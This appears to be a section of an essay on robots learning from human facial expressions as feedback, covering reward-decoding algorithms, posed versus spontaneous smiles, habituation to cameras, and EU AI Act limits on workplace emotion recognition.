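A teacher usually has a plan for when to encourage, and a learner that works out the plan can recover some of the evaluation that the encouragement hides. The earlier calculation treats encouragement as random, so designers who want deliberate cues have a good objection to it.

Ho and colleagues describe research in which human learners who thought a teacher didn't know their ability took praise as good news and criticism as bad news. Learners who thought she did know it reacted the other way round. They seem to have reasoned that a teacher who praises an ordinary performance can't expect much of the learner.

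Software can reason in a similar way. Ho and colleagues' more successful programs started with a list of every policy π that the teacher might have in mind and gave each one a probability. After each round of feedback f on an action a in situation s, they updated the probabilities by the rule

new P(π) ∝ old P(π) × P(f | s, a, π).

The last factor models the teacher. It is the probability that she would give this feedback if π were the policy she wanted. In these programs, the modeled teacher tended to reward correct actions and punish wrong ones, but a designer could model a teacher who also encourages beginners.

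Suppose the performer in the example still treats half of the bad actions as good, but follows a schedule. She encourages the robot after every bad action in the first half of the lesson and is honest in the second half. A learner that ignores the timing still gets 0.147 bits from each expression. A learner that knows the schedule gets no information from the first half and 0.531 bits from each expression in the second. Its average is 0.27 bits, almost twice as much from the same expressions.

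A learner that models the teacher's strategy can learn even from a blank face. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that do this by taking account of what a trainer means when she gives no feedback. Suppose, as an invented example, that good and bad actions are equally common, and one teacher smiles at 80% of good actions but reacts to only 10% of bad ones. If she doesn't react, the probability that the action was bad is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If another teacher frowns at 80% of bad actions but reacts to only 10% of good ones, no reaction makes it 82% likely that the action was good. TAMER would learn nothing from the lack of reaction in either case. According to Li and colleagues, Loftin's algorithms learned faster than ones that treated feedback as a numerical reward.

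MacGlashan and colleagues built a learner for teachers who judge each action against the learner's usual behaviour. They model this kind of feedback with a quantity called the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is how well the learner can expect to do if it carries on as usual, and Q(s, a) is how well it can expect to do if it takes action a now and then carries on as usual. If the bad route is worth 1 point, the detour 5 and the best route 8, the detour has an advantage of 4 for a dog that usually takes the bad route and −3 for one that usually takes the best. This matches the praise and punishment in their experiment. For a dog that always takes the detour anyway, the advantage is 0, but the participants punished that dog too. They seem to have compared it with a dog that ought to be improving.

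The resulting algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that it settles on a policy that no small change would improve. The proof still holds if the teacher measures actions against some other standard, such as a more demanding one, as long as she applies the same standard to every action in a given situation.

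TAMER has trouble with teachers who praise less as the learner improves. In one demonstration, a small wheeled robot learned from a burst of rapid rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TAMER predicted a reward of 4 for staying and 3.9 for moving. A reward of 1 is below the predicted 4, so with a step size of 0.1 the prediction for staying falls to 3.7, which is now lower than the prediction for moving. Under COACH, any positive reward makes the robot more likely to repeat the action. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH in under two minutes each, including two that it failed to learn with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew exactly what kind of feedback the algorithm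 required.

COACH doesn't distinguish encouragement from praise, however. If the teacher smiles at a bad grip to encourage the arm, COACH makes that grip more likely. The arm may still come to prefer better grips if it also tries them, because they get more smiles, but it could get stuck on the bad grip if it has nearly stopped trying others.

A learner can generally benefit from a teacher's strategy if it has roughly the right model of her and if her plan depends on something it can observe, such as the stage of the lesson or its own previous behavior. If she encourages the arm whenever she is in a good mood, her plan is effectively noise, because the arm can't observe her mood. The wrong model can also slow learning. One of Ho and colleagues' programs assumed that some tiles were good and others bad in themselves, so at first it tended to treat being on the path as the goal. It eventually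 learned the whole task, but its teachers had less success with it than with a program that assumed less.

If a teacher smiles at everything the robot does, it cannot learn her evaluation from her smiles, even with an accurate model of her reasons for smiling. Even when she reacts differently to good and bad actions, her expressions alone may not reveal her plan, since a robot that receives mostly smiles may be doing well or may have a kind teacher. The robot needs other evidence, such as whether the box fell.

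The teacher may also revise her own ideas about the robot. If she notices that the arm has begun to give her smiles less weight, she may smile more broadly or switch to frowning, and the robot's model of her will be out of date. A learner that assumes its teacher wants it to succeed will misinterpret feedback from anyone who doesn't, like the people Cui and colleagues feared might manipulate a hospital robot.

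## Do performed expressions differ, and can one decoder read both?

Allowing for a teacher's plans would be easier if software could tell which of her expressions were deliberate. Suppose a warehouse worker training a robot arm laughs in exasperation whenever it drops a box and smiles on purpose whenever it grips one well. She smiles in both cases, but the smiles mean opposite things, so the software has to tell them apart.

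A decoder might be able to tell deliberate expressions from spontaneous ones, because the brain seems to control them through partly different pathways. Damage to the area of the motor cortex that controls the face can leave a patient unable to raise one corner of her mouth on request, although both corners rise when she hears a joke. Damage elsewhere, for example in the thalamus, can have the opposite effect, leaving a patient who smiles evenly on request but lopsidedly when amused. The separation is only partial, since both pathways end at the same muscles and a healthy person can enlarge or cut short a spontaneous smile.

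### The marks of a posed smile

The best-known sign of a spontaneous smile is the contraction of the muscle around the eye, which lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eye. In 1862 the French anatomist Duchenne noted that this muscle contracts when people smile with enjoyment but not when they pose. Psychologists call the contraction the Duchenne marker, and Ekman used it to distinguish smiles of enjoyment from other smiles.

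Many people can produce the marker at will. In *Can Duchenne Smiles Be Feigned?*, Krumhuber and Manstead (2009) found it about equally often in people smiling at something amusing and in people told to smile. A broad smile tends to push the cheeks up anyway, so a teacher asked for a clear smile may produce the marker without trying to look sincere.

Posed and spontaneous expressions may also differ in asymmetry. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that posed expressions start more often on the right side of the face and spontaneous ones more often on the left. But *Movement differences between deliberate and spontaneous facial expressions* (Schmidt, 2006) compared both kinds of smile in the same people and, contrary to earlier results, found that the corners of the mouth moved no more unevenly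 in deliberate smiles than in spontaneous ones.

Size and speed look more promising. The deliberate smiles in Schmidt's study were larger, and the corners of the mouth moved faster both as the smile appeared and as it faded. People smiled spontaneously while following instructions to move their faces, so they knew researchers were interested in their expressions. Knowing about a camera evidently doesn't make every smile a posed one, since some of their smiles still differed measurably from the ones they made on request.

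Timing carries most of the information that separates spontaneous smiles from deliberate ones, according to *The timing of facial motion in posed and spontaneous smiles* (Cohn and Schmidt, 2004). The study found that spontaneous smiles were smaller and that their size was more closely related to their duration. To take invented figures, if spontaneous smiles need about a tenth of a second for each millimetre that the mouth moves, a 10-millimetre smile should take about a second to form, and one that forms in 0.4 seconds is probably deliberate. Cohn and Schmidt combined several measurements of how each smile began into a weighted score and classified the smile by whether its score passed a cut-off. This method classified 93% of smiles correctly, and 89% when it used only the timing measurements, so timing could reveal a deliberate smile even if its size were natural. Software that analyses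 single photographs would miss this evidence.

Dibeklioğlu, Salah and Gevers, in *Are You Really Smiling at Me?* (2012), built a similar detector that tracks the eyelids, cheeks and corners of the mouth. They tested it on the UvA-NEMO database, which has 1,240 spontaneous and posed smiles from 400 people aged 8 to 76. Eyelid movements were highly relevant to telling the two kinds of smile apart. This partly supports Duchenne's interest in the eyes, though the detector benefited from how the eyelids moved over time, not simply from whether the muscle contracted.

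Smiles in the database also moved differently at different ages. A follow-up, *Recognition of Genuine Smiles*, reports that classifying smiles separately by age group significantly improved the results, even when software estimated the person's age. A detector fitted to students might therefore be less reliable with older warehouse workers.

All of these detectors had to classify each smile as either spontaneous or posed. A teacher who knows her reactions train the robot may do something in between, such as slightly exaggerating a real smile. She may also get better at posing after a few weeks of practice. We therefore can't tell how often the same software would recognise her smiles from its high accuracy on smiles that people made once, at a researcher's request.

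### Are performed expressions easier to interpret?

If deliberate expressions are larger and faster, they should also be easier for people to interpret. Cong and colleagues tested this with 40 Dutch and 39 Chinese volunteers, who each produced spontaneous and deliberate expressions of eight emotions. The researchers captured the spontaneous expressions by filming the volunteers as they described times they had felt each emotion. The volunteers then posed each emotion as they would show it, without words, to someone they knew. Afterwards, the volunteers chose the few seconds of video that they thought best represented each expression.

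Other people watched the clips without sound and chose one of the eight emotions, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Dutch judges correctly identified 32.5% of the posed expressions and 18.7% of the spontaneous ones. Chinese judges watching Chinese volunteers correctly identified 40.2% and 18.7%. Posed expressions were also easier to identify in a third study, in which 1,500 people judged faces from both countries.

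The judges recognised unpleasant emotions better than pleasant ones when the expressions were posed, but pleasant ones better when they were spontaneous. In the Dutch study, their accuracy on spontaneous anger, disgust, fear and sadness was only 15% to 17%. Posing raised average accuracy from 16% to 35% for these four emotions, and from 21% to 31% for the four pleasant ones. If the same holds for teachers, asking them to perform their expressions would help most with recognising disapproval.

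The experiment may overstate the difference. In the spontaneous clips, the volunteers' mouths were moving because they were talking, and the judges couldn't hear the words that would have explained their faces. The spontaneous emotions also came from remembering past events, and the Dutch volunteers rated what they felt while remembering at 5.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.0 for the original events. Cong and colleagues also point out that the correct answer for a posed face is the emotion the volunteer was asked to show, while for a spontaneous face it is the emotion she was feeling, which she may not have shown at all.

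The "spontaneous" expressions also had an implied audience. The researchers had asked the volunteers to describe each event so that someone else could understand exactly how they had felt, and people who tell a story that way use their faces to help tell it. A teacher silently watching a robot arm may show even less expression.

A robot doesn't need to distinguish eight emotions, and software that confuses anger with disgust can still count both as disapproval. But in a 1976 experiment by Zuckerman and colleagues, which Cong and colleagues describe, judges rated how pleasant or unpleasant each person's emotion was, and these judges too were more often right about posed expressions than about spontaneous ones from the same people.

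Cong and colleagues mention tentative evidence that people with schizophrenia are typically worse than others at identifying posed expressions but better at identifying spontaneous ones. If that is right, the two tasks draw on partly different abilities, and software that is good at one may not be good at the other.

### Software that meets both kinds

Krumhuber and colleagues (2021), in *Emotion recognition from posed and spontaneous dynamic expressions*, showed human observers and a machine classifier video clips of both kinds of expression from many databases. The machine did better than the people on posed expressions that contained the textbook pattern for an emotion. On spontaneous expressions, the machine and the people were about equally accurate, and both did worse than on posed ones. The same software could therefore read both kinds to some extent, but designers who choose a classifier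 for its results on posed faces may find it less accurate with a teacher who hasn't been told how to react.

The voice seems to present the same difficulty. Batliner and colleagues (2003), in *How to Find Trouble in Communication*, wanted an automatic telephone service to detect when a caller was getting angry and needed a human operator. They applied the same measurements of melody, loudness and rhythm to acted anger and to the speech of people who believed they were talking to a real automatic system. The measurements became less reliable as the recordings came closer to real conversation. Batliner and colleagues therefore suggested also looking for other signs of trouble, such as callers repeating themselves. A robot could likewise treat it as a sign of trouble when a teacher has to say "the other box" three times, even if she says it calmly.

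Neither study fitted a decoder to people who didn't know its purpose and then tried it on people who did. A simple model with invented figures can show what to expect if the only difference is that performed frowns are bigger. Suppose the software measures how far a teacher's eyebrows drop after each event, and counts a frown if they drop further than some cut-off. After a bad event, the eyebrows drop by an average of 2 millimetres in uninstructed teachers and 4 millimetres in performers. After a good event, the average is zero in both groups. Readings follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and good and bad events are equally common.

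If m is the average drop after a bad event and c is the cut-off, the software is right with probability

½ × [Φ(m − c) + Φ(c)],

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. The best cut-off is halfway between the averages for good and bad events, so it is 1 millimetre for uninstructed teachers and 2 for performers. With the performers' cut-off, the software would detect only half of the uninstructed teachers' frowns, because Φ(2 − 2) = 50%. It would still be right about 98% of their good events, so its overall accuracy would be 74%. The table gives the other combinations.

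| Decoder fitted to | Cut-off | Accuracy with uninstructed teachers | Accuracy with performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed teachers | 1.0 mm | 84% | 92% |
| Performers | 2.0 mm | 74% | 98% |
| Equal numbers of both | 1.3 mm | 83% | 95% |

If performers only make their expressions bigger, a decoder fitted to uninstructed teachers will work well with them, though not as well as one fitted to performers. A decoder fitted to performers transfers less well to uninstructed teachers. This could matter in a warehouse even if everyone has agreed to perform, because a teacher who gets tired or forgets will go back to smaller frowns, and the robot will miss them and act as if she were satisfied. Fitting one decoder to both kinds of expression reduces accuracy only slightly for either group.

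Even with recordings of both kinds of expression, the software must be able to tell them apart to interpret the worker who laughs at dropped boxes and smiles on purpose at good grips. Suppose half of her smiles are deliberate and mean approval, while the rest are spontaneous and mean a dropped box. The robot then can't tell approval from a dropped box just by detecting a smile. If a detector classified 93% of each kind correctly, matching the overall accuracy of Cohn and Schmidt's detector, the robot could interpret 93% of her smiles correctly.

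The detector is less useful if she rarely performs. If only one smile in 20 is deliberate, it will correctly flag 93% of those, but it will also flag 7% of the far more numerous spontaneous ones. The probability that a flagged smile is deliberate is

(0.05 × 0.93) / (0.05 × 0.93 + 0.95 × 0.07) = 41%.

In that case the robot would make fewer mistakes by treating every smile as a sign of a dropped box, which would be right 95% of the time.

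Performing may also change when a teacher reacts. Reactions in the taxi experiment often began before the event, so a decoder fitted to them would be tuned to early reactions. A performer who waits for the arm to finish a movement may frown after the next one has started, and the decoder would then link the frown to the wrong movement. A decoder fitted to performers who wait might miss the early winces of uninstructed teachers. Designers could correct for the difference if they had labeled recordings of the same people reacting both spontaneously and deliberately.

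### What happened when Pfungst knew the secret

The horse Clever Hans had learned from years of involuntary cues before he met Oskar Pfungst, who could produce them on purpose. *Clever Hans*, Pfungst's book, explains that the horse's signal to stop tapping was a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head, not a facial expression. Pfungst later played the horse himself in a Berlin laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people each concentrated on a number. All but two made the head movement, though it was seldom as large as a millimetre.

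Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could make Hans give any answer he liked. He asked the horse to add 3 and 4, stayed bent forward until it had tapped 14 times, and then moved, and Hans stopped. When imitating the signal, Pfungst sometimes jerked his head more than he meant to, partly because he was concentrating so hard, but this doesn't seem to have mattered to the horse. Hans made no errors when Pfungst gave the signals deliberately and the numbers were small.

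The horse, trained on spontaneous cues, responded at least as well to performed ones. But Pfungst had identified the exact movement the horse was using. A teacher training a neural network would not usually know that, and might exaggerate her smile when the software was relying on her eyebrows. Pfungst's success also illustrates the manipulation that Cui and colleagues feared, since anyone who had learned the signals could control the horse's answers.

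Pfungst also claims that he could still give the signals in the "earlier naïve involuntary manner" after he had discovered them. He admits that this was "not easy". He had to concentrate on the number he wanted and keep his mind off the movement that would stop the horse. We have only his word that he wasn't moving his head on purpose, but the horse's mistakes support him. Once after his discovery, when he was feeling unwell, he asked Hans to subtract 1 from 9. The horse tapped 10, then 9 six times in a row, and finally 8. If Pfungst had been signalling deliberately, he could have stopped it at 8 the first time.

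In another of the laboratory experiments, Pfungst asked people to think of words such as "up", "left" or "yes" and guessed the word from tiny movements of their heads and eyes. He was right in 73% of 350 attempts with twelve people. When he told some people what gave them away, they found the movements very difficult to hold back, and in some cases almost impossible. Knowing about a cue therefore doesn't always give someone control over it. The signals to Hans could be suppressed, though, and the horse then answered wrongly.

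Attention could also spoil a cue that a person wasn't trying to hide. One woman thought of words while Pfungst responded to each with an arm movement. When she thought about the movement she expected him to make, she became confused and he guessed correctly less often, though she didn't know which of her own movements he was watching. A teacher who starts to wonder what the robot will do next might give poorer feedback for the same reason, without meaning to mislead it.

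### Cues that change without anyone noticing

Pfungst found that he could change people's involuntary movements by the way he responded to them. One man moved his eyes to the right when he thought "right" and to the left when he thought "left". Pfungst indicated each guess with his arm, pointing down for "right" and up for "left", and gave the man a false reason for the gestures. By the eighth attempt, the man's eyes had begun to go down when he thought "right" and up when he thought "left", and they kept doing so apart from one lapse. A second man developed new head movements after six attempts but kept his old eye movements.

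Neither man knew what Pfungst was studying, and neither noticed that his own movements had changed. When Pfungst questioned his subjects afterwards, they insisted that they had been thinking of the words and not of his arm. The second man's new movements gradually disappeared once Pfungst stopped using his arm and spoke his guesses aloud.

In a closed loop, a robot also responds to a teacher's cues with visible movements, which might change her reactions even if nobody has told her about the decoder and she isn't trying to influence anything. A decoder that kept learning from labeled examples could follow the change. A fixed one would gradually become less accurate, and its designers might wrongly suspect her of performing.

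These experiments need repeating before anyone relies on them. Pfungst knew what he expected to find, and he both made the guesses and watched the movements. The evidence that natural movements were displaced also comes from only a handful of people, who repeatedly thought of a few words. Watching a robot work is a very different task, and a frown at a bad grip may be harder to reshape than the direction of a glance.

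### Brain responses to errors

Some researchers measure the brain's reaction to a mistake rather than facial expressions. When a person sees a robot do something wrong, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic change in voltage called an error-related potential. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes these responses as automatic and involuntary. If that is right, a teacher would find them much harder to perform than a frown.

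Their software estimates the probability p that a stretch of brain activity contains an error response, and gives the robot a reward of

r = 1 − p.

The robot gets a reward of 0.2 for a reading that is 80% likely to be an error response, and 0.9 for one that is 10% likely. Kim and colleagues added these rewards to others for completing the task and avoiding collisions, and used the total to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and move it past four obstacles. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It never succeeded when it was rewarded only for finishing and penalised for collisions, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts when engineers also rewarded it for staying close to an ideal path. Results varied a great deal between training runs.

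The decoder was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people but barely better than chance for some. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Kim (2025) observes that better-than-chance decoding was often enough for results comparable to those from the engineers' rewards.

However, nobody was watching the simulated arm. During training, the software replayed brain recordings from a public dataset of 12 people who had seen a different robot make mistakes. These people could not have changed their responses to influence the arm, so the experiment didn't test whether responses stay the same when people know that a robot is learning from them.

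A teacher's brain responds to a robot's error only if she notices it, so she will not produce the response if she looks away. The response may also depend on what she expects, because the people in the dataset were reacting to robot behaviour that violated their expectations. After watching the arm drop five boxes, she might respond less to the sixth, though she still thinks the grip was bad. She would also be unlikely to forget that she was being recorded, because she would be wearing an electrode cap.

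## Can a teacher stay unselfconscious, and may she be kept unaware?

A camera on a robot arm is easier to forget than an electrode cap. A warehouse worker who hears that the arm learns from her face may stop thinking about it within a few days and frown at a bad grip much as she did before. But if the arm stops whenever she frowns, she may also have learned by then to frown on purpose.

### Getting used to a recorder

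People who wear a sound recorder all day seem to get used to it quickly. Psychologists use the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR), a portable device, to record short snippets of sound from daily life. Mehl and Holleran (2007), in *An empirical analysis of the obtrusiveness of and participants' compliance*, studied 96 people who wore it for two days and 11 who wore it for ten or eleven days. The wearers found it relatively obtrusive for about two hours and fairly unobtrusive after that.

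People who wear a recorder can apparently stop minding it while still knowing it is there. Manson and Robbins (2017), in *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, analysed data from 72 students in California who wore the device for three days. It recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, without showing when it was recording. California requires everyone in a private conversation to consent to a recording, so the students also wore a large button that read "This conversation may be recorded". On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their general awareness of the recorder at 3.0, but its effect on their behaviour at only 1.4 and its effect on their way of talking at 1.3.

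The button did not seem to make people change their behaviour more. Mehl and Holleran's two-day wearers, who had no button, reported slightly more change. The two studies were about ten years apart, and only the Californians were paid, so the button probably didn't put anyone at ease. But people can evidently feel that they act normally even with a visible, permanent notice.

It is harder to say whether they did act normally, because people can change without noticing, as Pfungst's subjects did when their eye movements shifted. The recorder also never responded to anything, and wearers could delete any clip before a researcher heard it. Most deleted none, but having the option may have helped them relax. By contrast, a worker can't later take back a frown that her robot has already learned from.

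The students had volunteered, too. They scored lower than a comparison group on Emotionality, a personality trait that includes anxiety and sentimentality. If anxious people tend to avoid such studies, habituation may look easier than it would among employees who can't opt out.

Cameras at home are a closer match to a household robot. Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, installed video cameras with microphones in ten volunteer households and logged their computer, phone and television use. After six months they concluded that people can gradually get used to surveillance even if they oppose it. They also examined what people did to regain privacy. This matters for a decoder because someone who has grown comfortable with a camera by learning which spots it doesn't cover will give the robot a biased sample of her reactions.

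### Three weeks with a coffee robot

Unlike these recordings, those in *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) captured people reacting to a robot. The researchers put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. Signs announced the recording, tape on the floor marked the recorded area, and customers consented on a touch screen before ordering. The researchers programmed the arm to make occasional mistakes, such as brewing without a cup, and it also made unplanned ones. Forty-nine people took part in 39 interactions.

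The signs did not stop people from reacting. Customers responded visibly or audibly to 42 of the 43 errors. *On Using Social Signals to Enable Flexible Error-Aware HRI* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2023) describes an earlier collection of laboratory recordings in which people visibly reacted to about 80% of 126 errors. The comparison is loose, because the laboratory coders looked for facial movement, while the hallway coders also counted talking, walking about and reaching in to help the robot. The hallway also had no period without signs, and people who disliked cameras could get their coffee elsewhere. At least eight times, someone approached the robot and left without ordering, though they may have left because of the coffee rather than the cameras.

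Customers talked to their companions after 51% of errors and to the robot after only 14%. Groups spoke about 69 sentences per interaction, and people alone spoke about three. The robot was a coffee machine that never answered, which made it a poor audience, so these results fit Fridlund's view that people need an audience for their reactions.

Smiles were again nearly useless as a sign of approval. Customers smiled at 60% of errors, and they smiled outside errors in 62% of interactions. Grimaces were more informative because the coders saw none except after errors, though they followed only 21% of errors. A robot that learned only from grimaces would rarely have been misled, but it would have missed about four in five errors.

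Customers also reacted late, taking nearly 19 seconds on average to respond to an error, compared with 3 seconds in the laboratory recordings. A few very long delays raised the hallway average, but people who are using their phones or talking with friends don't watch a robot continuously. By the time one of them winces, the arm may have completed several more movements, and a method like TAMER, which spreads credit over the last few actions, could attribute the reaction to the wrong one.

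Seven people came back at least once, and 14 of the 39 interactions were return visits. Five of the seven tended to stop filming the robot on their phones. Three tended to lose interest and walk off, look at a phone or read the consent form. Three who had earlier seen the robot fail now reacted when it succeeded, with remarks such as "oh it worked this time".

Seven people are too few to establish a pattern, and nobody asked them whether they had forgotten the cameras. But their behaviour suggests a problem with waiting for teachers to relax. The robot becomes familiar along with the camera, so a teacher who has stopped noticing the camera may also have stopped watching the arm. The meaning of her reactions also depends on what she expects. She smiles at a correctly placed cup if she saw the last one fall, but may not react once she has seen twenty placed correctly.

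### Learning to work the machine

The coffee robot did not respond to its customers' faces, so they had no such control to discover. When a machine does respond to people, they tend to investigate how. Pousman, Romero and colleagues (2008) placed Tableau Machine, an artwork that generates images in response to activity in the house, with families in three six-week deployments. The families began by trying to understand how their behaviour influenced it. It stayed puzzling, as its designers had made it ambiguous on purpose, but a robot arm that halts at every frown would be much easier to figure out.

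Kuikkaniemi and colleagues (2010), in *The influence of implicit and explicit biofeedback in first-person shooter games*, compared what 36 players did before and after they knew that their bodies influenced a shooting game. In some stages, either the players' breathing or the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with sweating, adjusted four attributes of their character. Other stages used simulated signals for comparison. The researchers then explained the connection, and the players repeated the two real biofeedback stages.

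Before the explanation, the biofeedback had no significant effect on how people experienced the game, even though their breathing was affecting it from the beginning. Perhaps small changes in a character are hard to notice in the middle of a gunfight. People may not notice, then, that they are in a closed loop. After the explanation, players were more immersed, enjoyed themselves more and could manipulate the game with body signals that had previously been a by-product of playing.

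Everyone played the explained stages last, so practice may account for some of the change. Breathing is also easy to control, more like a deliberate frown than an involuntary wince. But a teacher who worked with a robot for a week before learning that it read her face would go through a similar sequence, and the experiment suggests she might enjoy finding out.

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes the closest test with a physical robot. Twenty-eight people built a bench with a robot arm and then told it how to pack objects into boxes. For half of them, the robot relied on spoken reports of its mistakes, while for the other half it also monitored their faces and casual remarks.

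The face-reading software looked for expressions that resembled reactions to errors. If they filled more than half of a four-second window, and the arm was moving or had moved in the last three seconds, the robot paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person said that nothing was wrong, the software temporarily became less sensitive.

To control this robot, a person would have had to hold a frown for just over two seconds. Most people probably wouldn't have needed to exaggerate, because natural reactions in the laboratory recordings lasted about seven seconds on average. But a frown that had caused a false alarm might not work the next time, which could teach someone to hold it longer.

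The robot with the detector detected mistakes sooner in the bench task, after 9.0 seconds on average instead of 11.2. Participants also preferred the way it handled errors. The most interesting result for a closed loop is that people working with this robot also reported errors aloud sooner, after 9.8 seconds instead of 11.2 while building and 4.0 instead of 6.7 while packing. Stiber and colleagues suggest that the robot's questions encouraged people to speak up. If so, people adapted their speech to a responsive robot within a 50-minute session.

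However, the same figures could have arisen without anyone changing their behavior. Suppose four people would report an error after 6, 8, 12 and 14 seconds, an average of 10. If the robot interrupts with its question after 9 seconds, only the two fastest reports remain, and they average 7. The detector caught 38.5% of errors in the bench task and 53.8% in the packing task, so it could have removed many slow reports. The bench result is also statistically weaker than reported. Stiber and colleagues give p = 0.038, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.07 in the two-tailed test they say they used.

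Stiber and colleagues did not measure whether people's faces changed during the session, or report what participants knew about the cameras' purpose. The interviews give little sign that anyone connected their own reactions to the robot's questions. One participant thought the robot asked questions when it was "unsure about what it had done". However, another, without prompting, described an ideal robot as one that combined internal checks with "reading physical cues from the operator".

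The question may have made it harder for people to notice that their expressions affected the robot. A frown prompted a polite question, and the spoken answer determined what the arm did next. People therefore had a reason to give good answers but little reason to practise frowning. Each person took part only once, so it is unknown whether this would last through months of daily use.

### Why debriefing doesn't work for a product

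Researchers can withhold part of a study's purpose from participants for a while. Cui and colleagues told participants about the recording but not its full purpose, and debriefed them at the end. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the research is valuable enough to justify it and has no workable honest alternative. It also requires researchers to explain the deception as early as they can and let people withdraw their data. Withholding part of the purpose is milder than lying about it, but the reasoning is similar. The secrecy is brief, an independent reviewer has usually examined it, and participants learn the truth before they go home.

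A robot in daily use has no such end point at which to debrief people. If its maker debriefs the warehouse worker after the first day, she knows on the second day that her reactions train it. If the maker waits a year, she will have trained the robot for a year without agreeing to it. Withdrawing is also harder because the robot has already changed its grip in response to her face, and deleting the video doesn't undo that. She may never have volunteered, and the colleague who winced while walking past the camera didn't either.

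Secrecy is also a poor way to get reliable feedback, because a worker may notice from the robot's responses that it has been reading her face. She may then reasonably wonder what else her employer hasn't told her, and may show the robot fewer of her reactions from then on.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, secrecy will often be illegal as well. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required organisations to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the scope of the duty. Organisations must inform people by the time they are first exposed to the system, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. The Act exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

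The duty falls on the "deployer", which McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* describes as any organisation, or any individual acting in a professional capacity, that uses an AI system in its own operations. A hotel with a face-reading robot would have to tell its guests, but a private owner of the same robot would not have to tell her dinner guests.

Telling people about a system is not always enough to make its use legal. Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Stephenson Harwood stresses that giving notice doesn't make a banned use lawful. Improving the warehouse arm's grip is not a medical purpose, and preventing dropped boxes is a safety purpose only if they might hurt someone. If the arm's decoder counts as inferring emotions, an employer in the EU probably can't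 use it on the worker, even if she has agreed to it. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research.

Much therefore depends on whether a reward decoder infers emotions. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as a system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as images of their faces. Its explanatory recitals list satisfaction as an emotion, but they exclude from the definition the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a frown or a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

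The software that steered Arakawa and colleagues' robot car classified faces as happy, angry, sad and so on, so it clearly falls under the definition. The taxi decoder is less clear, because its designers could argue that it inferred gains and losses in a game, not the viewer's feelings. A regulator could reply that the method works only because viewers were pleased or displeased, and that the label on the output doesn't change what the software is for. It is harder to argue that a decoder fitted to a teacher's approval, like the one in the museum study, falls outside the definition, because approval is close to satisfaction.

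If faces show what people are about to do, as Fridlund believes, a decoder infers intentions even if it never infers an emotion. The word "intentions" could therefore bring the decoder under the duty to inform, although the text of the workplace ban mentions only emotions.

At work, deliberate signals are the easiest to defend legally. If a worker and a robot's designers have agreed that a raised hand means "stop", the software only has to detect the hand. An agreed frown is similar in principle, but the camera will also capture the worker's spontaneous frowns, and the employer would have to show that the software doesn't use them. Until a court or regulator rules on reward decoders, a cautious company would assume that the ban covers software that learns from workers' spontaneous expressions.

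### Designs that are open about the camera

Where the law permits a decoder, designers can tell people about it without asking them to do anything. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives the example of an emotion-tracking video game that displays a prominent pop-up before play begins. A robot could show a similar notice when someone first uses it, and keep a small light on whenever the camera is running. The habituation studies suggest that people might soon feel normal again.

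The notice should say that the robot learns from facial reactions, since people would want to know that, but it needn't list which expressions count. Listeners in the music experiment shifted towards whichever actions they had heard would count most. The biofeedback players also gained control after a specific explanation, and a more general one might have had less effect.

Designers can also delay the robot's learning without hiding it. A robot could store the day's reactions and learn from them overnight, and designers could say so in the notice. The worker would then be unable to try a frown and see its effect right away, but the arm would repeat a bad grip all day. The delay would stop workers from practising their reactions, but they would still have a motive to perform them. Music listeners changed their behaviour when they expected recommendations later, even though the player never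 responded to them.

Another option is to let teachers switch the decoder on for limited periods. They could then keep the camera off when they are tired or upset, but their reactions might be less spontaneous. EAR wearers needed two hours to get used to their recorder. If that period restarts whenever the camera is switched on, a one-hour session would contain only self-conscious reactions, while an eight-hour shift would include six hours of more natural ones. Nobody has tested whether the two hours apply to cameras or start again each time. If teachers opted in only on good days, their reactions would also make the robot's work look better than it is.

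A separate channel for deliberate signals, such as a button or a spoken phrase, seems the most useful addition. A teacher who can tell the robot directly to stop or keep trying has less need to do it with her face. Thomaz and Breazeal similarly found that people used rewards less for encouragement once they had another button for it. The deliberate signals would also supply new labels, so designers could refit the decoder as her reactions changed. But people who have a button may stop reacting, a risk Janssens and colleagues raised about their own experiment.

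The live error detector combined both channels, and nine of the 14 people who used it wanted something similar. Some people need the robot to ask before they will report a mistake. One participant hadn't planned to report a mistake because they doubted that the robot could fix it, but reported it when the robot asked. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong.

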